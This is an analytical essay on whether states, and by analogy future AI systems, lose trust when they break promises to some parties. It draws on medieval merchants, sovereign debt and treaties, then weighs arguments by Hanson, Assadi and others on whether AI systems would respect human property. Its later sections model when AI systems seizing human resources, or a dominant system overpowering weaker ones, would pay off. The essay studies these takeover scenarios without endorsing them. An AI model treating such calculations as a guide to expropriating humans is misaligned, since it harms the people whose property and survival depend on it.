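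A parallel survey in Argentina bears more directly on reputation, because it included people in another member state. Some participants read that Argentina might leave the Paris agreement, some read about the American withdrawal, and others read only background information. Reading that Argentina might leave reduced support for international law and for some agreements on other subjects, probably mainly human rights and security. Reading about the American withdrawal slightly reduced concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the Paris agreement, international law or other international institutions.

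News of a possible Argentine exit also reduced support for agreements in other fields, but this isn't a reputational spillover, because participants had changed their minds about the value of agreements, not about whether a partner would keep them. Arias and Bassan-Nygate did not measure whether Argentines trusted the United States less after it left. Someone can doubt every American promise and still support the Paris agreement as much as before. Schmidt's method could eventually test whether governments have developed such doubts, but it follows ratifications for seven years, and the first of these withdrawals happened only in 2025.

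## Can a state break its promises to one group and keep the trust of others?

In a selective breach, a state breaks its promises to one group while keeping its promises to others. If only the victims stop doing business with it, the state can escape an obligation and lose little by choosing victims whose business it doesn't need. It loses more if people who lost nothing also stop doing business with it.

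Foreign merchants in medieval Europe had to consider how the ruler of a distant port would treat them, because they could expect little military help from home. In *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a book chapter on these merchants, Greif describes an attack in Boston, in the east of England, around 1241. After a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, English merchants dragged the Fleming and five others from their lodgings, beat them, put them in the stocks and robbed the rest of the Flemings. A local ruler could prevent such attacks or ignore them, and he could also take the merchants' goods himself.

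### A merchant alone and a merchant in a guild

Merchants' best protection was often a guild, an association that could organise a boycott of a port where a member had been mistreated. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that guilds let rulers make promises of safety that merchants could believe.

Suppose each merchant pays the ruler 1 a year in tolls, and β, the ruler's weight on next year's income, is 0.9. One merchant's future tolls are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to the ruler. If the merchant's goods are worth 12, the ruler gains by seizing them. But if ten other merchants leave too, the ruler loses 11 × 9 = 99, which is more than the 12 he gains from the seizure.

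The threat of a boycott deters the ruler only if he can't rob all the merchants at once. If all eleven have goods in port, he could seize 132 worth and lose only 99 from the boycott. The threat protects them as long as no more than eight have goods there at the same time.

A merchant is in an even weaker position when the port is crowded. Suppose his goods are worth only 5, less than the 9 he will pay in future tolls. If the ruler seizes the goods and the merchant stops coming, the other merchants may do more business, and the ruler's income may fall by only 0.2 a year. The ruler then gains 5 and loses 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. A boycott by all eleven merchants would still cost the ruler 99, well above the 55 he could take from them together.

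Merchants can't stop a ruler from robbing them just by spreading word of each robbery. Greif considers a port that has grown to its most profitable size, where the last few merchants add almost nothing to the ruler's income. If each robbery drives away only the victim and a fixed number of other merchants who hear about it, the ruler can always gain by robbing a few merchants.

Robbing some merchants can even make a ruler more reliable towards the rest. With fewer merchants left, each is worth more to him, so he has a stronger reason to treat them well. Those he spared can work this out, and may be tempted to stay. A guild therefore had to tell its members about a breach and also stop them from going back. In 1284, German towns cut off food exports to Norway after an attack on a German ship, and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. The penalty for breaking an embargo on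 Novgorod was death.

These measures count against the idea that distrust spreads by itself. If robbing one merchant had convinced all the others that the ruler would rob them too, the guilds would have had less need to threaten their own members. A merchant who stayed away because he feared punishment by his guild was taking part in a direct sanction, whatever he thought of the ruler. Economists disagree about how much the guilds relied on such threats. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to force members to respect an embargo.

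### Bruges and Tabriz

The city of Bruges, in Flanders, cheated one group of foreign merchants while respecting the rights of others. German merchants obtained trading privileges there in 1252, but the city repeatedly violated them. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg, and they returned only after two years of negotiation. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards, who were well organised, but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The Germans' office in Bruges could not control merchants outside the city, so its threats had little effect.

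The Italians and Spaniards had seen the Germans cheated, but they could rely on their ability to leave together. Bruges changed its behaviour only after the Germans could do the same. When Bremen had refused to join the Norwegian embargo, the other German towns had excluded its merchants from every German trading office abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and afterwards the city kept its agreements with them. When they boycotted Bruges again in 1358, the city tried to divide them by offering privileges to merchants from Cologne, who refused.

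Tabriz, in Persia, is better evidence that distrust can spread. In 1340 its ruler confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa declared an embargo. The Genoese returned after he promised compensation and better treatment in 1344, but they lost goods worth 200,000 lire in new robberies and many of them died. When a later ruler invited both the Genoese and the Venetians to trade, neither would rely on a promise alone. The Venetians may have learned from what happened to the Genoese, although the new ruler also couldn't give them the guarantees they wanted. Either way, they were wary of the same kind of promise that Tabriz had broken.

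### Kings and their bankers

In 1283 Edward I of England complained that many merchants were staying away from his kingdom because their property was unsafe there. Yet he did not protect the property of his lenders. In 1290 he expelled the Jews from England and took over the debts that others owed them. Four years later he seized the assets of the Riccardi of Lucca, the Italian company that had been his main banker. In France, Philip IV expelled the Jews and seized their property in 1306, and in 1307 he arrested the Templars, a religious order that had long handled money for the French Crown.

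The Jews had no state that could retaliate. The Templars answered to the pope, but he did not save them. Other lenders still kept dealing with the English kings. Edward I soon replaced the Riccardi as his main bankers with the Frescobaldi of Florence, who had to leave England in 1311. Another Florentine company, the Bardi, later took over much of the business. In the 1340s Edward III stopped repaying the Bardi too.

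So the ruin of one banker did not drive away all the others. The newcomers had reasons to lend even if they doubted the king's honesty. Lending to him helped them obtain English wool, and they sometimes collected his customs duties to repay themselves, which made them less dependent on his word.

### Germany's creditors in the 1930s

Germany's treatment of its creditors in the 1930s is much better documented. After a financial crisis in 1931, the country was short of foreign currency to pay bondholders abroad. *Sovereign debt restructurings and international trade* (Accominotti, Albers and colleagues, 2023) uses archives from several countries to show how Germany decided whom to pay.

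In June 1933 Germany agreed to keep servicing the Dawes and Young loans, which its central government had taken out in 1924 and 1930. It would pay the interest on other German foreign bonds, including those of cities and companies, half in foreign currency and half in scrip, certificates that holders could cash at half their face value, so these bondholders lost a quarter of their interest. The Swiss government soon negotiated full value for its citizens' scrip by offering to buy more German goods, and Dutch bondholders also got preferential terms.

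The US State Department protested that Germany was discriminating against Americans because of their nationality. Under the terms for the first half of 1934, an American with $100 of interest due would receive $30 in cash and scrip worth about $47. The special arrangements for Swiss and Dutch holders continued.

John Foster Dulles, who represented American bondholders, warned in October 1933 that favouring the Swiss would encourage other creditors to compete in pressuring Germany. He was right. By April 1934 the British Treasury wanted equal treatment for all creditors or, failing that, a special deal for British citizens as good as the one the Swiss and Dutch had. Seeing others cheated led the British to bargain harder rather than leave.

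On 14 June 1934 Germany announced that it would suspend all payments on its long-term foreign debts, including the Dawes and Young loans. Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, threatened to set up a clearing office that would collect British importers' payments for German goods and use the money to pay British bondholders. Parliament approved the powers to do this two weeks later.

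| Home of the bondholders | What Germany stood to lose | First cut in interest on Dawes bonds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Little foreign currency, because Germany bought more from the US than it sold there | October 1934 |
| Switzerland | A large trade surplus | April 1935 |
| Netherlands | A large trade surplus | June 1935 |
| France | A trade surplus | July 1938 |
| Britain | A trade surplus, raw materials from the British Empire, and trade credit from London | July 1938 |

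Tomz argued that fear of trade sanctions can't explain this pattern, because Germany treated British bondholders better than American ones although it traded more with the United States. Accominotti and colleagues reply that Germany cared less about the volume of trade than about getting foreign currency and raw materials for rearmament. Trade with the United States used up foreign currency, so Germany had little to lose by offending Americans. This explanation fits the American case well but the Swiss and Dutch cases less completely, since both countries supplied Germany with plenty of foreign currency. However, the Swiss and Dutch governments also took measures that hurt German exports, which reduced Germany's ability to pay.

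German exports to Britain in 1936 were about as high as in 1933, while exports to the United States and to creditors in continental Europe had fallen substantially. Germany evidently kept its British trade despite cheating other creditors. But Britain needed little faith in German promises to keep trading, because its government could take what it was owed out of the payments for German goods. These differences between creditors may also help explain why studies that average over many creditor countries find no clear pattern in trade after default.

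Bond prices are a more direct measure of what investors expected. *Selective Default Expectations*, by Accominotti, Albers and Oosterlinck, uses daily prices of identical Dawes bonds in four European cities. Between June 1934 and August 1939, the yield, or annual return an investor would earn if Germany made every payment, averaged 6.3 percentage points higher in Paris than in London. French and British holders received the same interest throughout, so the gap mainly reflected French investors' fear that Germany would stop paying them first.

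News about relations between Germany and the bondholders' own country strongly affected this fear, while news about Germany's general ability or willingness to pay had no significant effect. British investors needed only to believe that Germany had too much to lose by cheating Britain, whether or not they thought it was honest.

*The Spectator*, in *Germany's External Debts* (1934), warned that Germany's default threatened the sanctity of contracts and could have serious consequences for all foreign loans. If that had happened, other borrowers would have suffered for Germany's conduct. The warning came within days of the announcement, so it is evidence that some people feared a general loss of trust, but not that one followed.

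### The order in which states pay

Lenders often know in advance that a government in trouble will treat them differently from other creditors. Accominotti and colleagues cite several studies in which defaulting governments discriminated between domestic and foreign creditors, or between classes of foreign creditor. One study they cite finds that investors will pay more for a government's bonds if they are governed by foreign law, presumably because the government can't rewrite that law.

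Governments also usually try to keep paying the IMF, even when they stop paying bondholders, because the IMF may lend to them when nobody else will. The IMF therefore need not expect a government that defaults on its bonds to default on its IMF loans too. Bondholders know when they buy that the IMF ranks ahead of them, and can ask for a higher interest rate to cover the risk. On Guzman's account, a government that follows this expected order should lose less trust than one that reverses it.

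Germany before the Depression shows how ranking creditors can encourage lending. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, which rescheduled Germany's war reparations, a foreign official could stop reparations from leaving the country if they endangered the currency, so in practice private lenders had priority over the Allied governments. Ritschl, in *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933*, attributes Germany's rush of foreign borrowing to this protection. Private lenders had little reason to fear a suspension of reparations, which would have left more foreign currency for repaying loans. The Young Plan of 1929 removed the protection, and lenders became more cautious, although international lending was already declining.

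### Treaties with Native American nations

The United States made hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them. Under Andrew Jackson's removal policy, the government stripped the Cherokee and other nations of land that treaties had promised them and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi claims that this also harmed the United States, because other tribes found it much harder to take American offers seriously and the resulting distrust made later wars worse.

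Assadi gives no source for this claim, but it is plausible. The Cherokee had taken up the farming that earlier American governments had encouraged, and they lost their land anyway. A nation that received a similar offer would have had good reason to doubt it. Its position resembled that of the Cherokee, so it could learn more from their treatment than a distant European government could.

But many nations had lost land themselves or could see settlers arriving, so they would have distrusted the United States even if they had never heard of the Cherokee. Statements by leaders who cited the Cherokee when they rejected an offer would be stronger evidence than the wars. The United States kept making treaties with Native nations until Congress ended the practice in 1871, but those treaties don't prove trust either, because a nation facing an army might sign one that it did not expect the government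 to keep.

European governments also kept making agreements with the United States. In 1842, four years after soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave, Britain signed a treaty that settled the disputed border between Maine and Canada. Britain had much more power to retaliate than the Cherokee did, and the United States valued its trade. Downs and Jones's theory predicts this difference, because cheating a weak partner is weak evidence of how a state will treat a stronger one. If Assadi is right, the damage spread to others in the same position as the victims, which would support the idea of a partial reputation more than that of a general one.

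### Claims that can change hands

A bondholder who expects a default can sell the bond, whereas a merchant whose goods a ruler has seized can't pass the loss to someone else. *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, by Broner, Martin and Ventura, shows that resale can protect foreign lenders even if default carries no penalty, not even a loss of reputation.

Suppose the citizens of the country whose income swings between 80 and 120 themselves borrow 20 from foreigners in a lean year. When the debt falls due, the government would prefer not to make its citizens pay foreigners, though it would still enforce debts between citizens. Foreigners who anticipate this put their claims up for sale. If a claim to 20 costs 15, any citizen who buys it makes a profit of 5, so citizens outbid one another until the price reaches 20.

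Once citizens hold all the claims, refusing to enforce them would only move money from some citizens to others. In the model, trading leaves the claims distributed so that the government does not want this redistribution, so it enforces the claims. The foreigners have already received their 20, and the country's people consume 100, as they would have if the government had been willing to pay foreigners. Lenders who foresee this are willing to lend.

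The country as a whole would be richer by 20 if all its citizens refused to buy. But each citizen can profit by buying, so the refusal is hard to sustain. As Broner and colleagues explain, resale therefore tends to move claims to people whom a state is more likely to repay.

The argument requires many competing buyers and a government that does not interfere with them. Broner and colleagues acknowledge that real governments have reasons to interfere. A government can impose capital controls, which restrict payments across its borders, or threaten not to honour claims that its citizens buy from foreigners. Resale was also difficult in the early 1980s, when poorer countries borrowed mostly from groups of banks, but it became easier once those countries began to sell more bonds.

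The Dawes bonds are a good test because resale was easy at first and then became impossible. Until June 1934, investors traded large numbers of the bonds between London, Paris, Zurich and Amsterdam, and prices in the four cities were roughly equal. A French holder who feared discrimination could sell to a British one, so the market price could not reflect the owner's nationality. Creditor governments then blocked trading across borders. Prices diverged and stayed different for years, as the theory predicts.

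Germans also bought back a great deal of their country's debt during the 1930s. However, *Foreign Debt and Secondary Markets* (Schioppa and Papadia, 2015) finds that German bonds sold at different prices inside and outside the country, and attributes this mainly to capital controls. *Foreign Debt, Capital Controls, and Secondary Markets* (Papadia and Schioppa, 2024) adds that the authorities strictly limited private purchases from abroad but allowed some in order to gain political support at home. A government can therefore also control resale selectively.

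Resale protects a creditor without changing anyone's opinion of the state. It does nothing for people who cannot sell their claims to someone whose rights the state will respect. The Cherokee might have been safer if they could have sold land to such buyers. But in 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that private buyers could not acquire valid title from Native nations, which left the federal government as the only lawful buyer.

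### Cross-default clauses

Lenders can also make selective default harder through their contracts. A cross-default clause lets one group of lenders treat a default on another debt as a default on their own, even if the government has never missed a payment to them. They can then usually accelerate their own debt, which means demanding immediate repayment in full.

Suppose a government owes 10 to one group of bondholders this year and 90 to other groups over the next twenty years. It can refuse to pay the 10 and keep to its schedule with everyone else, unless the other bonds have a cross-default clause, which lets their holders demand immediate repayment if the government defaults on another debt. The government may then suddenly owe the whole 100, and if it could barely find the 10, it will probably have to default on everyone.

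The other bondholders may decide not to use this right. If the government is still paying them on time, demanding full repayment immediately could provoke the default they want to avoid. Many contracts also require the holders of a minimum share of the debt, often a quarter, to agree before anyone can make this demand. Even if they agree, it is still hard to collect the money from a state.

A dispute between Brazil and the Dart family shows how a government can limit the threat of acceleration, in which creditors demand immediate repayment of the full debt. As Panizza and colleagues recount, the Darts bought $1.4 billion of Brazilian debt at a large discount and were the only creditors to reject a restructuring in 1993. Brazil's central bank kept $1.6 billion of the same debt so that the Darts would not become the only holders and gain the right to accelerate it. A New York court let the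 Darts pursue the missed interest but not accelerate the debt. In 1996 Brazil settled for $77 million in bonds and cash, which left the Darts much better off than the creditors who had accepted the restructuring.

Cross-default clauses may also cover only certain debts, such as those owed abroad. A government can then default at home without giving its foreign bondholders a right to immediate repayment. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble bonds but kept paying the dollar bonds it had issued since the end of the Soviet Union.

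Where a clause applies, a bondholder can use it without having lost any trust in the government. An oil company negotiating a drilling lease normally has no such right when the government defaults on its bankers, and must judge whether the government would honour the lease.

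## Would AI systems keep promises to humans to protect their standing with each other?

Writers who expect AI systems to honour human claims to property and payments picture an AI order, a society of many AI systems that trade, make contracts and settle disputes with each other. Like the oil company, a system that saw another one cheat a human would have to judge whether its own agreements were still safe.

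### The case for leaving humans alone

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer the locals, so he depends mostly on their respect for a newcomer's property. Hanson thinks humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law that they used with each other. The robots would not need to share human values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

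Hanson explained why robots might stick to such a law in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, published a day after the 2009 essay. He asked why the rest of society doesn't kill retirees and take what they own. Organising the attack would take a lot of resources, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would also make it easier to do to another small group, so everyone would have more to fear. A well-integrated group is also hard to attack, because its members would hear about the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

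Retirees have other protections, since most workers expect to grow old and many love their parents. But the difficulty of organising an attack doesn't depend on affection. Suppose a thousand AI systems have agreed to defend any owner under attack. A system that wants to rob humans must recruit enough of the others to outweigh the rest, and the risk of being reported grows with each one it approaches. A law could therefore restrain AI systems that care nothing for humans, as long as each expects most of the others to enforce it.

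Assadi developed the idea further in *The case for AI property rights*, which he last revised in January 2026. He proposes letting AI systems earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose if property rights collapsed. His argument is meant to work even if humans become "pure rentiers", who live on what they own and do no useful work. Combined with Hanson's, it has six steps:

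1. Hanson and Assadi both imagine many AI systems, none of which can overpower all the others.
2. Assadi expects these systems to depend on property and contracts for most of what they want.
3. Hanson adds that humans hold their property under the same law as the AI systems.
4. If some systems seized human property, both writers expect the others to worry that they might be next.
5. Both think this worry would cost the AI systems more than they gained from the seizure.
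6. AI systems would therefore respect human property out of self-interest, and Assadi argues that they would do so even if humans produced nothing.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues the opposite, that property rights always rest on power and would not survive an AI strong enough to overthrow the current system. Hanson and Assadi can accept that property needs power behind it, but they claim that AI systems would supply that power because the systems would need property rules themselves.

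### Distrust, precedent and lost trade

The fourth step can hide quite different reasons for restraint. Suppose an AI system that runs a shipping line stops paying dividends to its human shareholders.

If an AI-run shipping line broke a promise to humans, other AI systems might conclude that it breaks promises whenever it can, and refuse to lend to it. This would be a reputational spillover in the strict sense. They would avoid the shipping line but continue to deal with everyone else.

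They might instead think no worse of the shipping line, because any of them might have done the same, but still conclude that the rule protecting shareholders had weakened. They would then guard their assets more closely and invest less, whoever they were dealing with. An AI system would do this if it raised its estimate of the chance of losing its own property, whether or not it felt afraid.

The shipping line might also lose something its shareholders used to provide, such as work or the use of their land, even if no other AI system heard about the unpaid dividends.

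| Reason to respect human claims | How other AI systems react to a breach | Does it apply if humans have nothing to offer? |
|---|---|---|
| The breach makes the taker look untrustworthy | They avoid the taker | Yes |
| The breach weakens the rule that protects everyone | They protect their assets and invest less | Yes |
| The breach ends profitable trade with humans | They need not react at all | No |

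Assadi mostly means the weakened rule when he writes that everyone fears being next. He comes closer to reputation when he says that AI systems may still have to predict each other's future behaviour from their past behaviour. The research on sovereign debt is mainly relevant to reputation, and less relevant to whether AI systems would protect a rule they all use.

### What if humans still have something to sell?

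In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the trade each side would lose gives it a reason not to attack. Their model has only two players, humanity and an AI system, so there is no third party whose trust either could lose. Without enforceable contracts, each side does best by attacking. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and leaves the victim with nothing, while mutual attack leaves each with 1,000. If the two sides can trade under contract, each exchange is worth 3 to each of them. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

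This total gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only for very patient players. If each side values the next exchange at β times the current one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − β), which exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. With a β of 0.95, the series is worth just 60, however long it lasts. A β of 0.9994 per day is only about 0.8 per year, so daily trade could plausibly keep the peace, but yearly trade would require almost perfect patience. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers only to illustrate the idea, but a long future can't make peace worthwhile unless the trade is also frequent or valuable.

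Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade would be worth more, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems legal rights could help both sides expect peace.

Humans might have something to sell even if AI systems were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. An AI system that is short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it is short of energy, which humans also need to stay alive, it might do better to cut off their supply.

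Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, if they understood an offer. Humans and AI systems can talk to each other, but humans would still need something AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans ever have nothing left to offer, trade will no longer protect them and AI systems will do best by seizing humans' resources. Assadi's argument is meant to cover that case.

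A seizure can also hurt outsiders directly. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took all the assets of the merchants it condemned. Foreigners who had lent to an imprisoned merchant couldn't get their money back, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. An AI system that had lent money to humans would similarly have a stake in their property. But whoever seized the property could satisfy that lender by repaying the loan and still leave the humans with nothing.

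### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi uses Alaska to illustrate the fear of being next. He estimates the state's total wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans' concern for Alaskans partly stops them, but he thinks the main reason is that taking everything from one group would destroy trust in property and ruin the economy.

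$1 trillion shared among roughly 340 million other Americans is about $3,000 each. Even a small worry about losing a house or a pension would outweigh that, so the explanation is plausible. But Alaskans have many other protections, so the example can't show how much this one matters. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast on AI research, Filan points out that Alaskans would fight back, and says he sees himself as being in much the same position as an Alaskan. Someone in Ohio who watched Alaska being robbed could easily imagine Ohio being next, but an AI system might not identify with a human landlord in that way.

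Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik government's policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and abolished private trade. Assadi tells Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Within a few years, Lenin gave up on abolishing property.

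Some of the collapse must be due to the First World War and the Russian Civil War, which Assadi mentions. The bigger difficulty is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, so peasants had less reason to plant. If AI systems did all the work and humans only collected rent, taking the rent would not directly weaken anyone's reason to work. The Bolsheviks also attacked private property in general, so Russians didn't have to guess from someone else's loss whether their own property was at risk. War Communism is therefore good evidence that an economy needs secure property for the people who produce things, but weak evidence about the effects of a selective breach.

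Some selective breaches alarmed outsiders much less. Edward I seized the assets of his main bankers and soon found other bankers, and investors from countries that had lost nothing in a debt renegotiation generally stayed.

Assadi also uses hunter-gatherers to argue that property rights come from practical need, not from human instinct. In many such groups, a successful hunter had to share his kill or face ridicule, exclusion and sometimes murder. If property rights do come from practical need, AI systems without human instincts might adopt them too. But these groups also show that a society can function while making owners give up what they have. AI systems might settle on a rule that lets owners keep their property only while they do useful work.

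### How much cooperation would a seizure have to destroy?

An example with invented figures shows what the fifth step requires. Suppose human claims are worth 20 to the AI systems, and all their future cooperation with each other is worth 1,000 today. Ignoring the cost of any conflict with humans, the systems gain if they jointly seize the claims, unless the seizure destroys more than 20/1,000, or 2 percent, of the value of their cooperation.

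The two percent threshold applies to the average loss across everything that might happen. If a seizure has a 10 percent chance of causing a breakdown that eliminates 30 percent of future cooperation, the average loss is 3 percent and the seizure isn't worthwhile. If the breakdown would eliminate only 10 percent, the average loss is 1 percent and the seizure is worthwhile.

The break-even point also falls if the economy grows faster than human claims. When humans own half as much as the AI systems' cooperation is worth, a seizure is profitable unless it destroys more than half of that cooperation. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually. If human claims stay at 20 while the value of cooperation grows to 10,000, a seizure becomes unprofitable if it destroys more than 0.2 percent of that cooperation. Humans might therefore be safer once they own only a tiny share of the world's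 wealth, although robbing such a small group might also alarm the AI systems less.

It matters, too, how many systems take part. Suppose there are ten equal systems, so each one's future cooperation is worth 100.

| Systems that share the human claims | Gain for each taker | Loss of its own cooperation that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 2% |
| Five | 4 | 4% |
| One | 20 | 20% |

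If one system takes everything and weakens the general rule enough to cost each system 5 percent of its cooperation, the ten systems lose 50 in total. The taker loses 5 but gains 20, so concern for the rule wouldn't stop it. That concern would, however, give the other nine a good reason to stop the taker.

Reputation works better when only one system takes from humans, because the other nine can refuse to deal with it, and it could lose up to 100. But the nine would lose its business too, and might be tempted to resume trading with it, as medieval merchants were when their guilds declared an embargo. If all ten take part, reputation offers humans very little protection, because every system is guilty and each needs the others. Only damage to the general rule would then make the seizure a mistake.

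With many systems, there are also more that could start a seizure. Filan worries that each might have a small chance of robbing humans, perhaps 0.5 percent, and that the first robbery would give the others less reason to hold back. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 200 independent systems would rob humans is about 63 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AI systems might police each other to protect the property system.

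AI systems could also seize only part of humans' claims. Assadi accepts that partial expropriation has sometimes been economically rational. In the illustration, a tax of a tenth of human claims would bring in 2, so AI systems would gain from it unless it destroyed more than 0.2 percent of cooperation. Governments routinely tax property without causing a panic, so concern for reputation would protect humans better against losing everything at once than against losing a little every year.

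### Cutting out only the unproductive

Filan's main objection is that AI systems could rob humans without threatening anyone who still does useful work. If everyone understood that only the unproductive would lose their property, productive AI systems would have no reason to expect to lose theirs.

Assadi replies that working systems will not be useful forever. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. One day newer systems will do everything A does, and A will have to live on its savings, as humans do. If A has helped establish that the useless can be robbed, it will then have no protection.

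This reply depends on how much A cares about what happens to it after it becomes obsolete. Suppose A expects that to happen in 20 years, when it will have savings worth 500. Joining in a robbery of humans now would gain it 2 but raise its chance of losing those savings by 10 percentage points. If A values each year at 0.95 times the year before, the added risk amounts to a loss of about 18 today, which exceeds the gain, so A should refuse. If A values each year at only 0.7 times the year before, the loss is about 0.04 and A should join in.

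Some AI systems might not want to retire, and Filan notes that a company building an AI to work would prefer one that didn't. Such a system could still need its savings. In Assadi's example of an AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips, the AI could work and invest to buy them. It would still want to buy them after losing its job.

A system that could always upgrade itself might never expect to become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too, but Filan thinks upgrading humans would probably be harder, because engineers could design AI systems for easy upgrading and nobody designed the human brain that way.

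People's treatment of animals gives some reason to doubt that expecting to be overtaken makes anyone kinder to the weak. Filan observes that people don't spare pigs for fear that AI systems will one day treat humans the same way. He thinks that even most people who work on the risks from AI are not vegetarian. Assadi answers that most people have never considered the possibility, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. He adds that pigs don't respect others' rights, so people have no mutual agreement with them to break. Human owners in an AI order would be part of such an agreement.

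Assadi also argues that even if the strongest systems are sure they will never become obsolete, they might still need weaker systems, which could go on strike or demand higher wages after seeing humans robbed. Filan supposes that the strongest do 60 percent of the work and the weaker ones 40 percent, and asks why the strongest wouldn't destroy the weaker systems and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap systems may always be the best choice for simple jobs. Either would give the strongest systems a reason to keep the weaker ones confident about their property, but that wouldn't help humans if the weaker systems felt safe anyway because they were still useful.

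### When one system dominates

The argument fails if one AI system can do everything it needs by itself. Such a system doesn't need others to trust it or property to be secure, because it depends on nobody's promises. In the illustration, the value of its future cooperation falls from 1,000 to zero, and any human claim becomes worth taking. Assadi accepts that property rights are not a good solution if a single AI quickly becomes almost godlike.

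He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster, at 5 to 10 percent. This is a personal judgement based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. He expects slower progress because such an explosion would have to happen without many new computer chips or much new outside data. If he is wrong about that, a single dominant system would be more likely.

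The argument holds only if there are several independent AI systems or groups with comparable power, so that none can ignore the others. Having many systems doesn't rule out domination, because a million copies that act together are effectively one decision-maker. Salib and Goldstein worry that easy coordination between copies could remove the incentives that protect humans.

These systems must also expect to depend on each other's promises for a long time, which corresponds to the enduring benefits of cooperation in the lending models. A system that expects to overtake all the others next year has little reason to protect its reputation or the rules until then. The others might foresee this and stop trusting it now.

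Uncertainty about future rank matters for a similar reason. A system that can't tell whether it will be strong or weak in twenty years has an incentive to support rules that protect the weak. A system that is sure it will stay strong can support a rule against robbing useful systems while still robbing humans.

Hanson and Assadi both think humans would be safer if AI systems gained power gradually while living under the same law as humans. Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the people who carried it out is the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. The colonists fought the Aboriginal inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The two groups had never shared a system of property, so a colonist could take Aboriginal land without casting doubt on the deeds to his own farm. AI systems that had held shares and leases alongside humans for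 decades would find it harder to take human property without casting doubt on their own, unless they could agree on a clear line between human owners and themselves.

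## Could AI systems trust each other while breaking promises to humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, think AI systems would easily distinguish between a system that wrongs humans and one that wrongs other AIs. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that several AI systems of similar ability will ever coexist, but suppose for the sake of argument that they do and that one steals from humans. They think the others probably wouldn't see it as a thief, just as nobody who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he steals from people.

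The farmer is a selective keeper, who respects his neighbours' property but not the hen's. If most AI systems that would cheat a human are like him, breaking a promise to a human is weak evidence that a system would cheat other AI systems. Suppose AI systems believe that half of them keep every promise, 45 percent keep promises only to other AI systems, and 5 percent keep none. When one of them cheats a human, the others' estimate of the chance that it will keep its promises to them falls from 95 to 90 percent. If selective keepers were rare, the others' trust could collapse, as the treaty partners' trust did in the earlier example of a default.

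The comparison with the farmer works only if AI systems already expect that many of them will keep promises to each other while breaking promises to humans. People know from long experience that a farmer who collects eggs is usually honest with the neighbours. AI systems would have no such experience the first time one of them robbed humans, but smaller breaches could provide it beforehand. If AI-run shipping lines had underpaid their human shareholders for years while always paying each other, AI lenders would learn little about their own risk from a line that stopped paying humans altogether.

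### A line between humans and AI systems

An AI system that expects to become obsolete should worry about a rule that only the useless can lose their property, but not about a rule that only humans can, because it will still be an AI system when it is obsolete. This weakens Assadi's argument that AI systems would protect human owners for fear of being next. Assadi himself lists giving property rights only to AI systems as one of the obvious alternatives to the present system.

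Slavery in the United States is a disturbing precedent because it shows that a society can deny one group all rights without destroying trust among everyone else. For generations, until the Civil War, Southern courts enforced contracts and property rights between white people while the law treated most black people as property. Everyone recognised the racial boundary, so a poor white farmer had little reason to fear that he would be enslaved next.

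American slavery is a less useful precedent for a society taking away rights that a group already has. Most enslaved people had never held property under American law, so slaveholders were not cancelling property rights that their neighbours had recently recognised. Enslaved people also did valuable work, whereas the humans Assadi describes might do none. Edward I's treatment of the Jews of England is a closer precedent because he had relied on them as lenders before he expelled them. Other lenders kept dealing with him.

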